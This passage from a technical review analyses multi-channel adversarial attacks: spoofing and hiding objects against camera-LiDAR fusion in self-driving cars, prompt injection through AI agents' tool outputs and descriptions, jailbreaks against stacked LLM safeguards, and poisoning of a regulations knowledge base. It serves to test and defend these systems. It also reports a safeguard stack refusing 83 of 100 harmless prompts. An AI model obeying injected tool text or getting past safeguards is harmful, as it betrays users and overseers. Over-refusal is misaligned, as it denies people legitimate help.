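How strictly a system requires its camera and LiDAR to agree depends on its fusion method. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang et al., 2021) studied Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems that use late fusion with hand-written rules. Such rules can compare the two sensors' detections, for example by requiring their outlines to overlap. In a cascade, the camera detector marks an object in the image, and a second network then searches for it among the LiDAR points in that direction. Feature-level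 fusion, in which one network combines features from both sensors, has no explicit check, so any consistency requirement must be learned in training.

### False LiDAR points with and without the camera's support

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tests spoofing, which means feeding false signals to a sensor, on the LiDAR alone. The researchers added false points to KITTI, a dataset of recorded drives, and left the camera images unchanged. In the naive version of the attack, the points imitate a partly hidden vehicle, and the attacker ignores what the camera sees.

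Naive spoofing worked well against LiDAR-only detectors when the false vehicle was close to the front of the car. Against the fusion systems FPN, FCN and AVOD, it generally succeeded less than 5% of the time. FPN and FCN resisted it because they are cascades, in which the second network doesn't look for an object where the camera detector has found nothing. AVOD uses feature-level fusion and was similarly resistant, which suggests that a network can learn to require support from both sensors.

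EPNet, another feature-level system, remained vulnerable. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to report objects that aren't there. Nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. A second sensor therefore does not guarantee protection, even when the general method of fusion is the same.

The camera's check is also limited, because one camera cannot measure distance. If an attacker places false LiDAR points in line with a real car, but nearer or farther away, they fall on the same part of the image as the car. The camera's correct detection of the car then appears to confirm an object at the wrong distance. The researchers call this a frustum attack, after the cut-off pyramid of space that a rectangle in the image covers.

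In one example, 20 false points placed 7 metres behind a car led FPN to report the car there, although 238 real points marked its true position 25 metres away. A size check might miss this error, because a car 1.5 metres tall at 25 metres would have to be about 1.9 metres tall to look the same size at 32 metres, which is plausible for a van. At 55 metres it would have to be 3.3 metres tall, so a size check would work better against large displacements.

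Nearly all real cars between 15 and 60 metres away could serve as cover for a false detection, though FCN was less vulnerable beyond 40 metres. The researchers counted a car as "attackable" if at least one of many combinations of distance and number of points worked, so this figure is not comparable with the rate of under 5% for naive spoofing. A fair comparison would give the naive attacker as many attempts. The experiment still shows that an attacker can often get past the camera's check without manipulating the camera.

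Attacking LiDAR alone could also hide real cars. At 35 metres, at least one setting made half of the vehicles disappear in every tested system except EPNet. A defence called CARLO gave attackers a new way to hide cars. CARLO rejects an object if many laser pulses seem to pass through it, since a solid car should block them. An attacker could make CARLO reject a real car by adding false points behind it, which worked over 40% of the time at 50 metres. CARLO protects LiDAR-only detectors, but any check that discards inconsistent objects creates a similar risk.

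Driving software also compares detections over time and can ignore an object that appears once or jumps implausibly. This makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. In a simulated two-second sequence, Hallyburton and colleagues made a false car appear to accelerate towards the victim. FPN detected the false car at 8 of its 10 positions, and the tracking software accepted those detections.

### Coordinated evidence without the controls

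If fusion systems reject false LiDAR points because the camera image shows nothing there, adding a matching false object to the image should make the attack far more successful. Khan and Hasan tested this by inserting false cars into 200 KITTI scenes and false pedestrians into another 200, each as both an image patch and a matching cluster of LiDAR points. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported the right type of object at the intended location with a confidence above 0.5.

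| False object | Scenes | Successes | Success rate | Mean confidence when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 176 | 88.0% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 | 83.0% | 0.56 |
| Total | 400 | 342 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

Khan and Hasan conclude that consistency between the sensors can defeat fusion, but they report no results for the false image alone or the false points alone, so nobody can calculate the interaction. If the points alone succeeded in 5% of scenes and the image alone in 2%, the independence baseline would be 6.9%, and a joint rate of 85.5% would be an extreme case of synergy. If the points alone succeeded in 85.5% of scenes and the image alone in none, the same joint rate would mean that the image added nothing.

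The second possibility is serious because of the detector they used. They describe the system as an early-fusion pipeline, but also simply as a pre-trained PointPillars model. Hallyburton and colleagues classify PointPillars as a LiDAR-only detector, as do Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a review of attacks on self-driving cars. If they used the standard version, the false image could not have affected the detector's output, and the experiment measured only a LiDAR attack.

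The false objects also came from real cars and pedestrians in KITTI's training scenes. A good detector should recognise such realistic objects, and Khan and Hasan call the same percentages "detection rates". The result may therefore reveal more about how well PointPillars recognises cars and pedestrians than about fusion.

Using the rate of under 5% from the 2021 study as the missing LiDAR-only control would be misleading, because the two studies used different detectors and different false points. A proper test would measure all four conditions of the 2×2 design on one fusion system. A fifth condition, with the false image and the false points in different places, would show whether the attack's success depends on the two inputs agreeing on location or only on the amount of false evidence. All five conditions can be tested without attack hardware.

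The original experiment used no such hardware either. Khan and Hasan edited recorded data to imitate the effects they expected from a projector aimed at the camera's view and a LiDAR spoofing device. They acknowledge that sensor noise, lighting and imperfect synchronisation could change the outcome. The 85.5% success rate therefore applies to an attacker who has already produced two well-matched false readings.

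### One object that misleads both sensors

Hiding an obstacle is simpler for an attacker, because if both sensors miss it, there are no detections whose position, size or time could fail to match. Cao and colleagues altered the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, so that both the camera detector and the LiDAR detector would miss them. The attack needs only one physical object because altering its shape changes both inputs: the pixels in the image and the points where laser pulses hit.

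They tested the altered objects by rendering them into 100 KITTI scenes in which both detectors recognised the normal versions. An attack succeeded only if both detectors missed the object, so it would also work against a system that reports anything either sensor detects. The attack succeeded in every scene for the traffic cone and a bench, and in 91% to 97% of scenes for a toy car, depending on the pair of detectors. Random dents of about the same size in the cone succeeded in only 8% of scenes, so the effect depends on choosing the shape carefully.

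The usual argument for redundant sensors assumes that they fail for different reasons. If each sensor misses one object in 100 and the failures are independent, both miss only one object in 10,000. That calculation doesn't apply when one cause affects both sensors. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that uses objects to interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar simultaneously.

A shared cause does not prove synergy, though. Cao and colleagues report how often both detectors missed the object, but calculating the interaction would require the fused system's error rate when only one sensor receives the altered shape. A physical object presents the same shape to both sensors, but a digital test can render the altered cone for one and the normal cone for the other.

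Physical tests suggest that the attack works, but the evidence is limited. In a miniature setup with a real camera and a real LiDAR, both detectors missed an altered, 3D-printed cone at 18 of 20 positions (95% confidence interval about 70% to 97%). The full-size road test covered only LiDAR, because the team lost access to its test vehicle. The LiDAR detector missed an altered cube in 107 of 108 frames, compared with 15 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the normal cone in none.

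### When the camera alone is enough

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, showed that an attacker can hide objects from a fusion model without attacking its LiDAR. They attacked six models through the camera, which engineers often consider the less important sensor for locating objects in three dimensions. They used each model's gradients to design a printed patch, which was meant to hide an object when placed on it or everything nearby when placed on the road.

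The table shows the targeted object's average detection score and, for the road patch, mean average precision across all object types. Both range from 0 to 1. The table also includes BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, for comparison.

| Model | Target's score, no patch | Target's score, patch on it | Precision, no patch | Precision, patch on road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
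| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

A patch on the object worked against every model. It reduced the average score of the fusion models from 0.728 to 0.156. The intact LiDAR data offered some protection at most, since the fusion models' scores fell by 69% to 89%, compared with 90% for the camera-only model. A patch on the road hurt only the two BEVFusion models, even though all six fusion models combine the sensor data at an early stage. The stage of fusion is therefore not enough to predict how much an attack on one sensor will affect a model.

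Cheng and colleagues attacked the camera but did not test a combined attack on camera and LiDAR. Adding a LiDAR attack could lower the average score by at most another 0.156, so the two attacks would probably be redundant for this goal and these models.

These results are compatible with the failure of naive LiDAR spoofing against FPN, FCN and AVOD. The naive attacker wanted to create an object, which the camera data could rule out, and knew nothing about the model, whereas Cheng and colleagues wanted to remove an object and could optimise the patch against the model itself. The studies also tested different systems, so they don't show that cameras are generally easier to attack than LiDAR.

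The physical test used real photographs of people crossing a road, with and without the patch, but took its LiDAR data from the original dataset. The people stood in positions similar to those of the pedestrians in the recorded scene. The patch lowered their average detection score from 0.672 to 0.217. This is good evidence that a camera can pick up the printed pattern, but no LiDAR scanned the photographed scene.

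### Counting causes instead of channels

The number of channels an attack reaches is a poor guide to its difficulty. Cao and colleagues point out that attacking each sensor separately costs more than using their single object and requires precise synchronisation, which the object does not. An attack on two sensors may even require cheaper equipment than an attack on one. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a review of 71 papers on sensor spoofing, puts laser equipment for attacking LiDAR at more than $1,000 and specially shaped objects at $100 to $1,000, though printing a full-size cone requires an industrial printer.

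A more useful question is how many separate things the attacker must place or operate, and how closely they must match.

| Study | Goal | Sensors manipulated | What the attacker needs | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallyburton and colleagues | Create, move or hide an object | LiDAR | One device in line with a real car | False points in real LiDAR data, with device and victim stationary |
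| Khan and Hasan | Create an object | Camera and LiDAR | Two synchronised devices | None |
| Cao and colleagues | Hide an object | Camera and LiDAR | One altered object | Both sensors in miniature, LiDAR only at full size |
| Cheng and colleagues | Hide an object | Camera | One printed patch | New photographs combined with recorded LiDAR data |

The frustum attack needs only one device because a real car supplies the matching camera evidence. The attack that Khan and Hasan propose has no real object to rely on, so the attacker must produce both the camera and LiDAR evidence and keep them aligned as the victim moves. This attack and the altered cone differ in difficulty, even though both reach two sensors.

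### How much of the evidence is physical

None of the four studies tested a full-size attack on a moving car with both sensors working. The wider literature has similar gaps. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception and found that only 15 included real-world tests. Most used simulations or recorded drives that the researchers had edited. Only 7 studies concerned the fusion of several sensors, and 4 of those manipulated more than one sensor.

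These counts are approximate because the review's summary table contains errors. For example, it lists KITTI as the dataset Cheng and colleagues used, but they used nuScenes. The overall imbalance is large enough that a few misclassified studies would not change it.

In their review, Khan and colleagues blame the shortage of physical evidence partly on cost and access. Researchers need synchronised equipment, instrumented cars and closed tracks, and manufacturers rarely disclose how their systems combine sensors. Common simulators also don't model how a camera responds to a laser or how a LiDAR receiver processes false pulses. Khan and colleagues add that many researchers recommend sensor fusion as a defence against the attacks they find, without testing whether it works.

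Digital tests are likely to exaggerate the success of coordinated attacks more than that of attacks on one sensor. If two devices each produce the intended false reading in 80% of frames, independently, both work in only 64% of frames, and the attack will fail in some of those because the readings don't line up. A digital test that inserts both readings in every frame, exactly aligned, leaves out these failures, so it can make the two attacks look more synergistic than they would be on the road. This problem is much smaller for a single object that misleads both sensors, because its effects on them are aligned automatically.

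## What this means for threat models and testing

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. For a system with several input channels, it should state which channels each attacker can write to and what resources that takes. It should also state whether one action reaches several channels, and whether the attacker can coordinate the changes across them.

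### Which channels an attacker can reach

The table answers these questions for six attackers, most of them familiar from earlier studies.

| Attacker's action | Channels reached | Main cost | Can the attacker match the changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload an edited video | Picture and sound | Editing the file | Yes |
| Publish an altered image | Image | Editing the file | No, because someone else writes the prompt |
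| Email the user of a phone agent | Screenshot and text description | One email | Automatic, because both show the same words |
| Publish a tool for AI agents | Tool description and tool output | Getting people to install the tool | Yes |
| Place an altered object on a road | Camera and LiDAR | An industrial printer | Automatic, because both sense the same shape |
| Project an image and spoof LiDAR | Camera and LiDAR | Two devices | Only with precise alignment |

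The fourth row concerns agents that use external tools, such as a search engine or a calendar. An agent reads each tool's description before choosing one, then reads the chosen tool's output. The tool's publisher writes both texts, while someone whose web page the tool retrieves can influence only the output.

An experiment that gives the attacker one channel supports conclusions only about attackers limited to that channel. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that converts untrusted text into an image before a model reads it, on the idea that models are less likely to obey instructions in images. When six models received one instruction as text and a conflicting one as an image, they were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the text. Against a fixed set of malicious instructions in documents, the defence lowered the attack success rate from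 80.4% to 7.1% on Kimi-K2.6, but only from 100% to 64.3% on Grok 4.3.

The attacker in these tests writes one document or one tool output, always as text. The paper states that the defence does not protect against attacks through images. But anyone who can send an email can usually attach a picture, so a threat model that includes email needs a further test that combines text and a picture in one attack.

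### The cheapest attack that works

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers, and a fraudster wants it to accept a new bank account number. The agent can check three channels for confirmation: the supplier's email, the scanned invoice and the supplier's record in an online portal. Faking the email takes 1 hour and convinces the agent in 2% of attempts. Forging the invoice takes 3 hours and works in 50% of attempts. Breaking into the portal takes 30 hours and works in 90% of attempts.

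The table shows the average hours of work per successful fraud, by the number of confirmations the agent requires. The averages apply if the fraudster can keep trying and the forgeries succeed independently of one another.

| Channels attacked | Hours per attempt | One confirmation required | Two confirmations required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 1 | 50 | Impossible |
| Invoice | 3 | 6 | Impossible |
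| Portal | 30 | 33 | Impossible |
| Email and invoice | 4 | 8 | 400 |
| Email and portal | 31 | 34 | 1,722 |
| Invoice and portal | 33 | 35 | 73 |
| All three | 34 | 36 | 74 |

If either forgery suffices, the fraudster does best to forge only the invoice. Forging the email too raises the success rate only from 50% to 51% and takes another hour. If the agent requires two confirmations, the easiest attack is on the invoice and the portal, and it takes about 12 times as much work.

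The assumption of independence matters far more under the stricter rule. A fraudster can attach the forged invoice to an email that explains the change of bank, and each may make the agent more likely to accept the other. If the pair succeeds in 20% of attempts instead of 1%, the expected time falls from 400 hours to 20. Above a success rate of about 5.5%, attacking the invoice and email takes less time than attacking the invoice and the portal.

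The company could treat an email and its attachment as one source and always require confirmation from the portal. The fraudster could then no longer get two confirmations from a single message, and every attempt would take more than 30 hours, however well the email and invoice match.

### Two opposite mistakes

A company that assumes attacks compound may spend money on detecting joint attacks while leaving a single channel open to attack. If the payment agent requires only one confirmation, software that detects coordinated emails and portal entries won't stop a forged invoice. Similarly, an expensive defense that hides a car's LiDAR data from attackers doesn't help if a printed patch in front of the camera is enough to make the fusion model miss an object.

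A weak test can also wrongly suggest that a second channel adds nothing. In visual entailment, adding a separately prepared text change made an image attack less successful, but adding a coordinated one made it slightly more successful. Single-channel tests also can't detect inputs that are harmful only together. Someone who tested the fraudster's email and invoice separately and multiplied their success rates would expect the pair to work 1% of the time, and would probably not test them together.

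Testers have to attack each input separately, as strongly as they can, to find any that is vulnerable on its own. They also need an attacker who coordinates changes across several inputs to find dangerous combinations.

### The weakest channel depends on the model

Testers can't rely on results from one model to identify the weakest channel in another. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) placed an identical malicious instruction in either a tool's output or its description. They made 6,830 attempts on 13 models performing simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The table shows average attack success rates in percent.

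| Model | Tool output | Tool description |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 37.5 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9 | 6.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 29.4 |

The two channels look about equally dangerous on average, but some models are much more vulnerable on one channel and others on the other. Someone who tested only tool outputs would conclude that GPT-5.4 is perfectly safe and that Gemini-3-Flash is much safer than GPT-4.1. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order when the instruction moved to the other channel. About half would change order if the two rankings were unrelated, so a model's rank on one channel barely predicts its rank on the other.

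Most models were less extreme than the three in the table. The higher of a model's two success rates exceeded its tool-output rate by 9.1 points on average, but the median difference was only 1.4 points. Without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, the average falls to 2.1 points. Both channels are therefore worth testing because a few models have a very large weakness in one of them, and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

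Earlier results on the same model help predict which channel will be weaker on new tasks. Sakib and colleagues found each model's weaker channel on three groups of tasks and used it to predict the weaker channel on the fourth. The prediction was right in 40 of 52 cases, or 76.9% (95% confidence interval 59.6% to 92.3%). The predictions did not carry over to models from a different provider.

None of the attacks used tool outputs and tool descriptions at once, although the publisher of a malicious tool controls both. Testing both together would be most informative where each channel is moderately vulnerable on its own. On banking tasks, for example, the instruction succeeded against Qwen3-32B in 49.3% of attempts through tool outputs and 59.0% through descriptions. Placing it in both channels should succeed about 59% of the time if the two attacks work on the same tasks, and about 79% if they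 succeed independently.

Defences can also protect one channel and leave another open. In tests on three models, repeating the user's request lowered the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through tool descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withholds tool descriptions from the model stopped every attack in both channels, but it also reduced the share of the user's own tasks that the agents completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

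### A test plan

A reasonable plan starts from the list of attackers and goes through these steps for each one:

1. Attack every channel the attacker can reach, one at a time, with an attack that adapts to the system and its defences.
2. Attack every pair of those channels, using the same examples, the same goal and the same budget per channel as in the single attacks.
3. Let the joint attacker choose both changes together and leave either channel alone. Run a naive combination as well if some real attackers can't coordinate.
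4. Give a single-channel attacker the joint attacker's total budget and number of attempts, to see whether the gain comes from the second channel or from the extra effort.
5. Attack all the channels in the attacker's reach together, even if no pair was dangerous.
6. Run every condition at least three times, and record the result for each example.

Tests need adaptive attacks because fixed ones can make a defence look complete. Converting text to images reduced the success rate of a fixed set of malicious instructions in documents to 0% on GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. When Zhang and colleagues used automated attackers that learned from the models' responses, and 144 hours of work by human experts, the worst-case rates were 17.8% and 10.7%. A joint attack has more settings to tune than an attack on one input, so a fixed joint attack probably falls even further short of the worst case.

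Repeated runs of the same attack show how much two results differ by chance. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran an attack three times on an unprotected language model, trying to make it comply with 100 harmful requests. The attack succeeded about 74% of the time, but the correlation between the outcomes of two runs averaged only 0.62. Attacks on two different channels are unlikely to overlap more than two runs of the same attack. A correlation of 0.6 between an image attack and an audio attack might therefore mean that they break essentially the same examples.

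Two runs may not be enough to establish this yardstick. On a more resistant model, the correlation was 0.50 between the first two runs, but it was 0.24 and 0.17 for the other two pairs. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the AI model they used to judge the answers changed its verdict in 4.7% of repeated judgements of the same text, so some examples will seem to change groups even when the attacked system behaves identically.

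Testing every combination of attacked channels takes 2ᵏ conditions for k channels, while testing only the clean inputs and attacks on one channel or two takes 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2.

| Channels | All combinations | Clean, singles and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 11 |
| 6 | 64 | 22 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 |

Listing the possible attackers reduces the number of channel combinations to test. Suppose a system has six channels and three attackers who don't cooperate. One can write to channels 1, 2 and 3, another to 3 and 4, and the third to 5 and 6. They can produce only 12 combinations of attacked channels, so full coverage takes 13 conditions, including the clean one, instead of 64. If one action always changes two channels together, as an email does on a phone, those two count as one channel for that attacker. Testing them separately still helps in deciding which to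 protect.

Testers can also stop adding channels once an attack succeeds almost every time, because they can learn nothing more about that goal at that budget.

It is much riskier to drop a channel from testing just because attacking it alone has no effect. With a dual-key backdoor or a gated model, one change may do nothing unless the other is also made. A first round of about 100 examples per condition is enough to notice a jump from 0% to 40%. Testers can save larger samples for conditions where a difference of a few percentage points would change a decision.

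### Checks that fail together

Defenders often rely on several checks so that one catches what another misses. Suppose two checks miss an attack with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their failures is ρ. The probability that both miss it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, both miss 1% of attacks when their failures are independent, 5.5% when the correlation between their failures is 0.5, and 10% when they always fail together. Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the checks fail independently, which can cause as large an error as assuming independence between attacks.

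*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) uses such a product to analyse ECA, a system that controls what an AI agent may do on a web page. The agent can act only if separate programs confirm the facts that make the action safe, such as who owns the page. One program reads the page's code, another reads the text in a screenshot, and another reads the accessibility tree, a structured description of the page that screen readers use. Assuming "pairwise independence", the paper uses the product of the programs' separate error rates as an upper bound on the probability that they all wrongly confirm a fact.

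That assumption is enough for two programs, but with three the bound requires all the failures to be jointly independent. Suppose each program fails half the time, and the third fails exactly when the other two both fail or both work. Any two of them fail independently, yet all three fail together 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% given by multiplying their failure rates.

A more practical reason for doubt is that one person who writes a real web page can influence all three sources, because a browser builds both the visible page and the accessibility tree from the page's code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not apply if an attacker controls the sources jointly, and they tested joint attacks. Three of these tests combined attacks that the improved programs always detected, and none of the 300 attempts succeeded. Another combined two attacks that always fooled the unimproved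 programs, and all 100 attempts succeeded.

Both results match the product, but they would have matched it no matter how dependent the programs were. The table shows the range of mathematically possible joint failure rates for two checks.

| Each check fails | Product | Lowest possible joint rate | Highest possible joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of the time | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% of the time | 1% | 0% | 10% |
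| 50% of the time | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| 100% of the time | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When attacks fool each program either 0% or 100% of the time, only one joint success rate is possible, so the tests can't show whether the programs' failures are dependent. Attacks that fool each program about half the time would be far more informative.

The paper has better evidence that using several sources helps. When ECA consulted only one source, 40% of the attacks that relied on false information got through. When it consulted all three, none of 140 unsafe actions got through (95% upper bound 2.67%). Zhang and colleagues sensibly conclude from their joint attacks that security depends on strengthening each source as well as keeping the sources independent.

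Multiplying the success rates of attacks on individual safeguards can greatly underestimate how often a single prompt gets past all of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed protected the language model Vicuna-7B with filters, detectors and other safeguards against harmful requests. When they attacked six of these safeguards one at a time, between 65% and 75% of attempts succeeded against each. Multiplying the six rates predicts that 14% of attempts would succeed against all six together, but 57% did.

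The product is far off mainly because it counts the model's own resistance six times. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. By the same calculation, six safeguards that did nothing would appear to reduce the success rate to 16%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a better estimate, counting only the requests on which the attack had beaten all six safeguards in separate runs. This predicted a 47% success rate, still 10 points too low. Chance probably explains much of the gap, because the estimate treats a request as safe if any of the six partly random attacks happened to fail. For example, two of the filters blocked none of 100 optimised prompts, so combining them should make no difference. The estimate for that pair was 65%, but the measured rate was 72%, close to the rate with no safeguard.

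The correlation between the failures of any two of these six safeguards was between 0.49 and 0.65, about the same as between repeated attacks on the unprotected model. The safeguards may therefore fail together mostly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever protects the model.

Adding a seventh safeguard, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers, reduced the success rate against the whole stack to 2%. Alone, this safeguard let through 3% of attempts, but it let through 19% when Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to another kind of attack with a thirtieth of the search budget, so even a single safeguard's strength depends on the attacker.

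Safeguards can also interact in ways that affect ordinary users. The stack of seven refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts. Of those 83, 60 were also refused by at least one safeguard on its own, so the other 23 refusals resulted from combining them.

### Testing defences in every combination

The 2×2 design also works for defences. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tests three safeguards in all eight combinations. The system they protect answers questions about UK building regulations, and the attacker adds documents containing false values, such as the wrong width for an escape stair. One safeguard filters out documents of unknown origin, another compares the system's stored facts with official values, and the third checks each answer against the evidence it cites.

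Without a defence, five false passages per question made the system give the attacker's value on 33 of 150 questions. Six of the seven combinations of safeguards met the target for reducing these answers, but every combination with the evidence check did so by refusing 69% to 80% of the attacked questions, and accuracy without an attack fell by up to 74 points. A low attack success rate may therefore mean that the system is refusing to answer.

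He reports that the safeguards interacted so strongly that nobody can isolate each one's contribution. This makes sense if one safeguard refuses most questions, because the others then have little left to prevent. Their measured benefit is smaller when that safeguard is active, much as a second attack adds little once errors are near their maximum. Removing one safeguard at a time from the full set would miss this and could make a useful filter look worthless.

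The study also found a route that the defences did not cover. The system stores documents both as passages and as a network of facts with short descriptions. When the filter excluded a document's passages, wording from that document still reached the model through the descriptions. This happened in 14 of the 16 measurable cases involving a genuine amendment to the regulations, and text from the false documents reached the model the same way. A list of input channels should therefore include every route a document can take to the model, because a single upload can arrive by more than one.

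### Training and guarantees for several channels

Developers can also train the model to be less sensitive to attacks. VARMAT, a training method by Zhang and colleagues, adds the sum of the gradient sizes for all channels to the training loss as a penalty. A vulnerable channel usually has a large gradient, so training reduces the penalty most by making the model less sensitive to that channel. The method therefore targets the most vulnerable channels without developers having to set a weight for each.

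To find the vulnerable channels, the researchers multiply the size of each channel's gradient by the size of its features. They leave the features out of the training penalty because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the features towards zero, which would destroy useful information. The training examples change all channels at once, and each channel's budget is the same proportion of the size of its features.

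The method's robustness gains of 11% to 22% are against changes to the model's extracted features, and an attacker may not be able to produce those changes by altering the original sound or text. Like the researchers' attack formula, the penalty has no cross term, so it doesn't directly target pairs of changes that reinforce each other. Testers should repeat the whole plan after such training, because a different channel may now be the weakest.

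A mathematical guarantee avoids the need to guess what the attacker will try. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes its method as the first certified defence for models with several types of input. The method assumes an attacker who knows the model completely and can change all the inputs at once, up to a fixed number of elements in each, such as pixels or short pieces of sound.

The method keeps a small random selection of elements from each input, discards the rest and asks the model for an answer. It does this many times and returns the most common answer. Most selections contain none of the elements the attacker changed, and the attacker has no influence on the answers they produce. If input i has nᵢ elements, of which the method keeps kᵢ and the attacker changes rᵢ, the share of selections that avoid every change is

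q = ∏ C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ)/C(nᵢ, kᵢ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the answer is certain to stay the same if its share of the votes leads the runner-up's by at least 2(1 − q). In practice the method estimates the vote shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

For example, suppose the method keeps 100 of 10,000 pixels and 20 of 1,000 pieces of sound. If the attacker changes 10 pixels, about 90.4% of selections avoid them, and the required lead is about 19 percentage points. Changing 5 pieces of sound has almost the same effect. If the attacker does both, about 81.7% of selections avoid all the changes, and the required lead is about 37 points. An answer that leads by 30 points is guaranteed to withstand either attack alone but not both together.

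Multiplying the probabilities is justified here because the defender makes the random selections independently for each input, and they stay independent even if the attacker coordinates the changes perfectly. But in ECA, the product depends on how the attacker's changes affect the different programs, which the defender doesn't control.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on finding the road in camera and depth images and on recognising emotions from video and sound. They report better guarantees than those from an existing single-input method that they extended to several inputs. The guarantee depends on how many elements an attack changes, not on how much it changes each one. An attack that alters every pixel slightly, or mixes a spoken sentence into the whole soundtrack, therefore changes far more elements than the guarantee could usefully cover.
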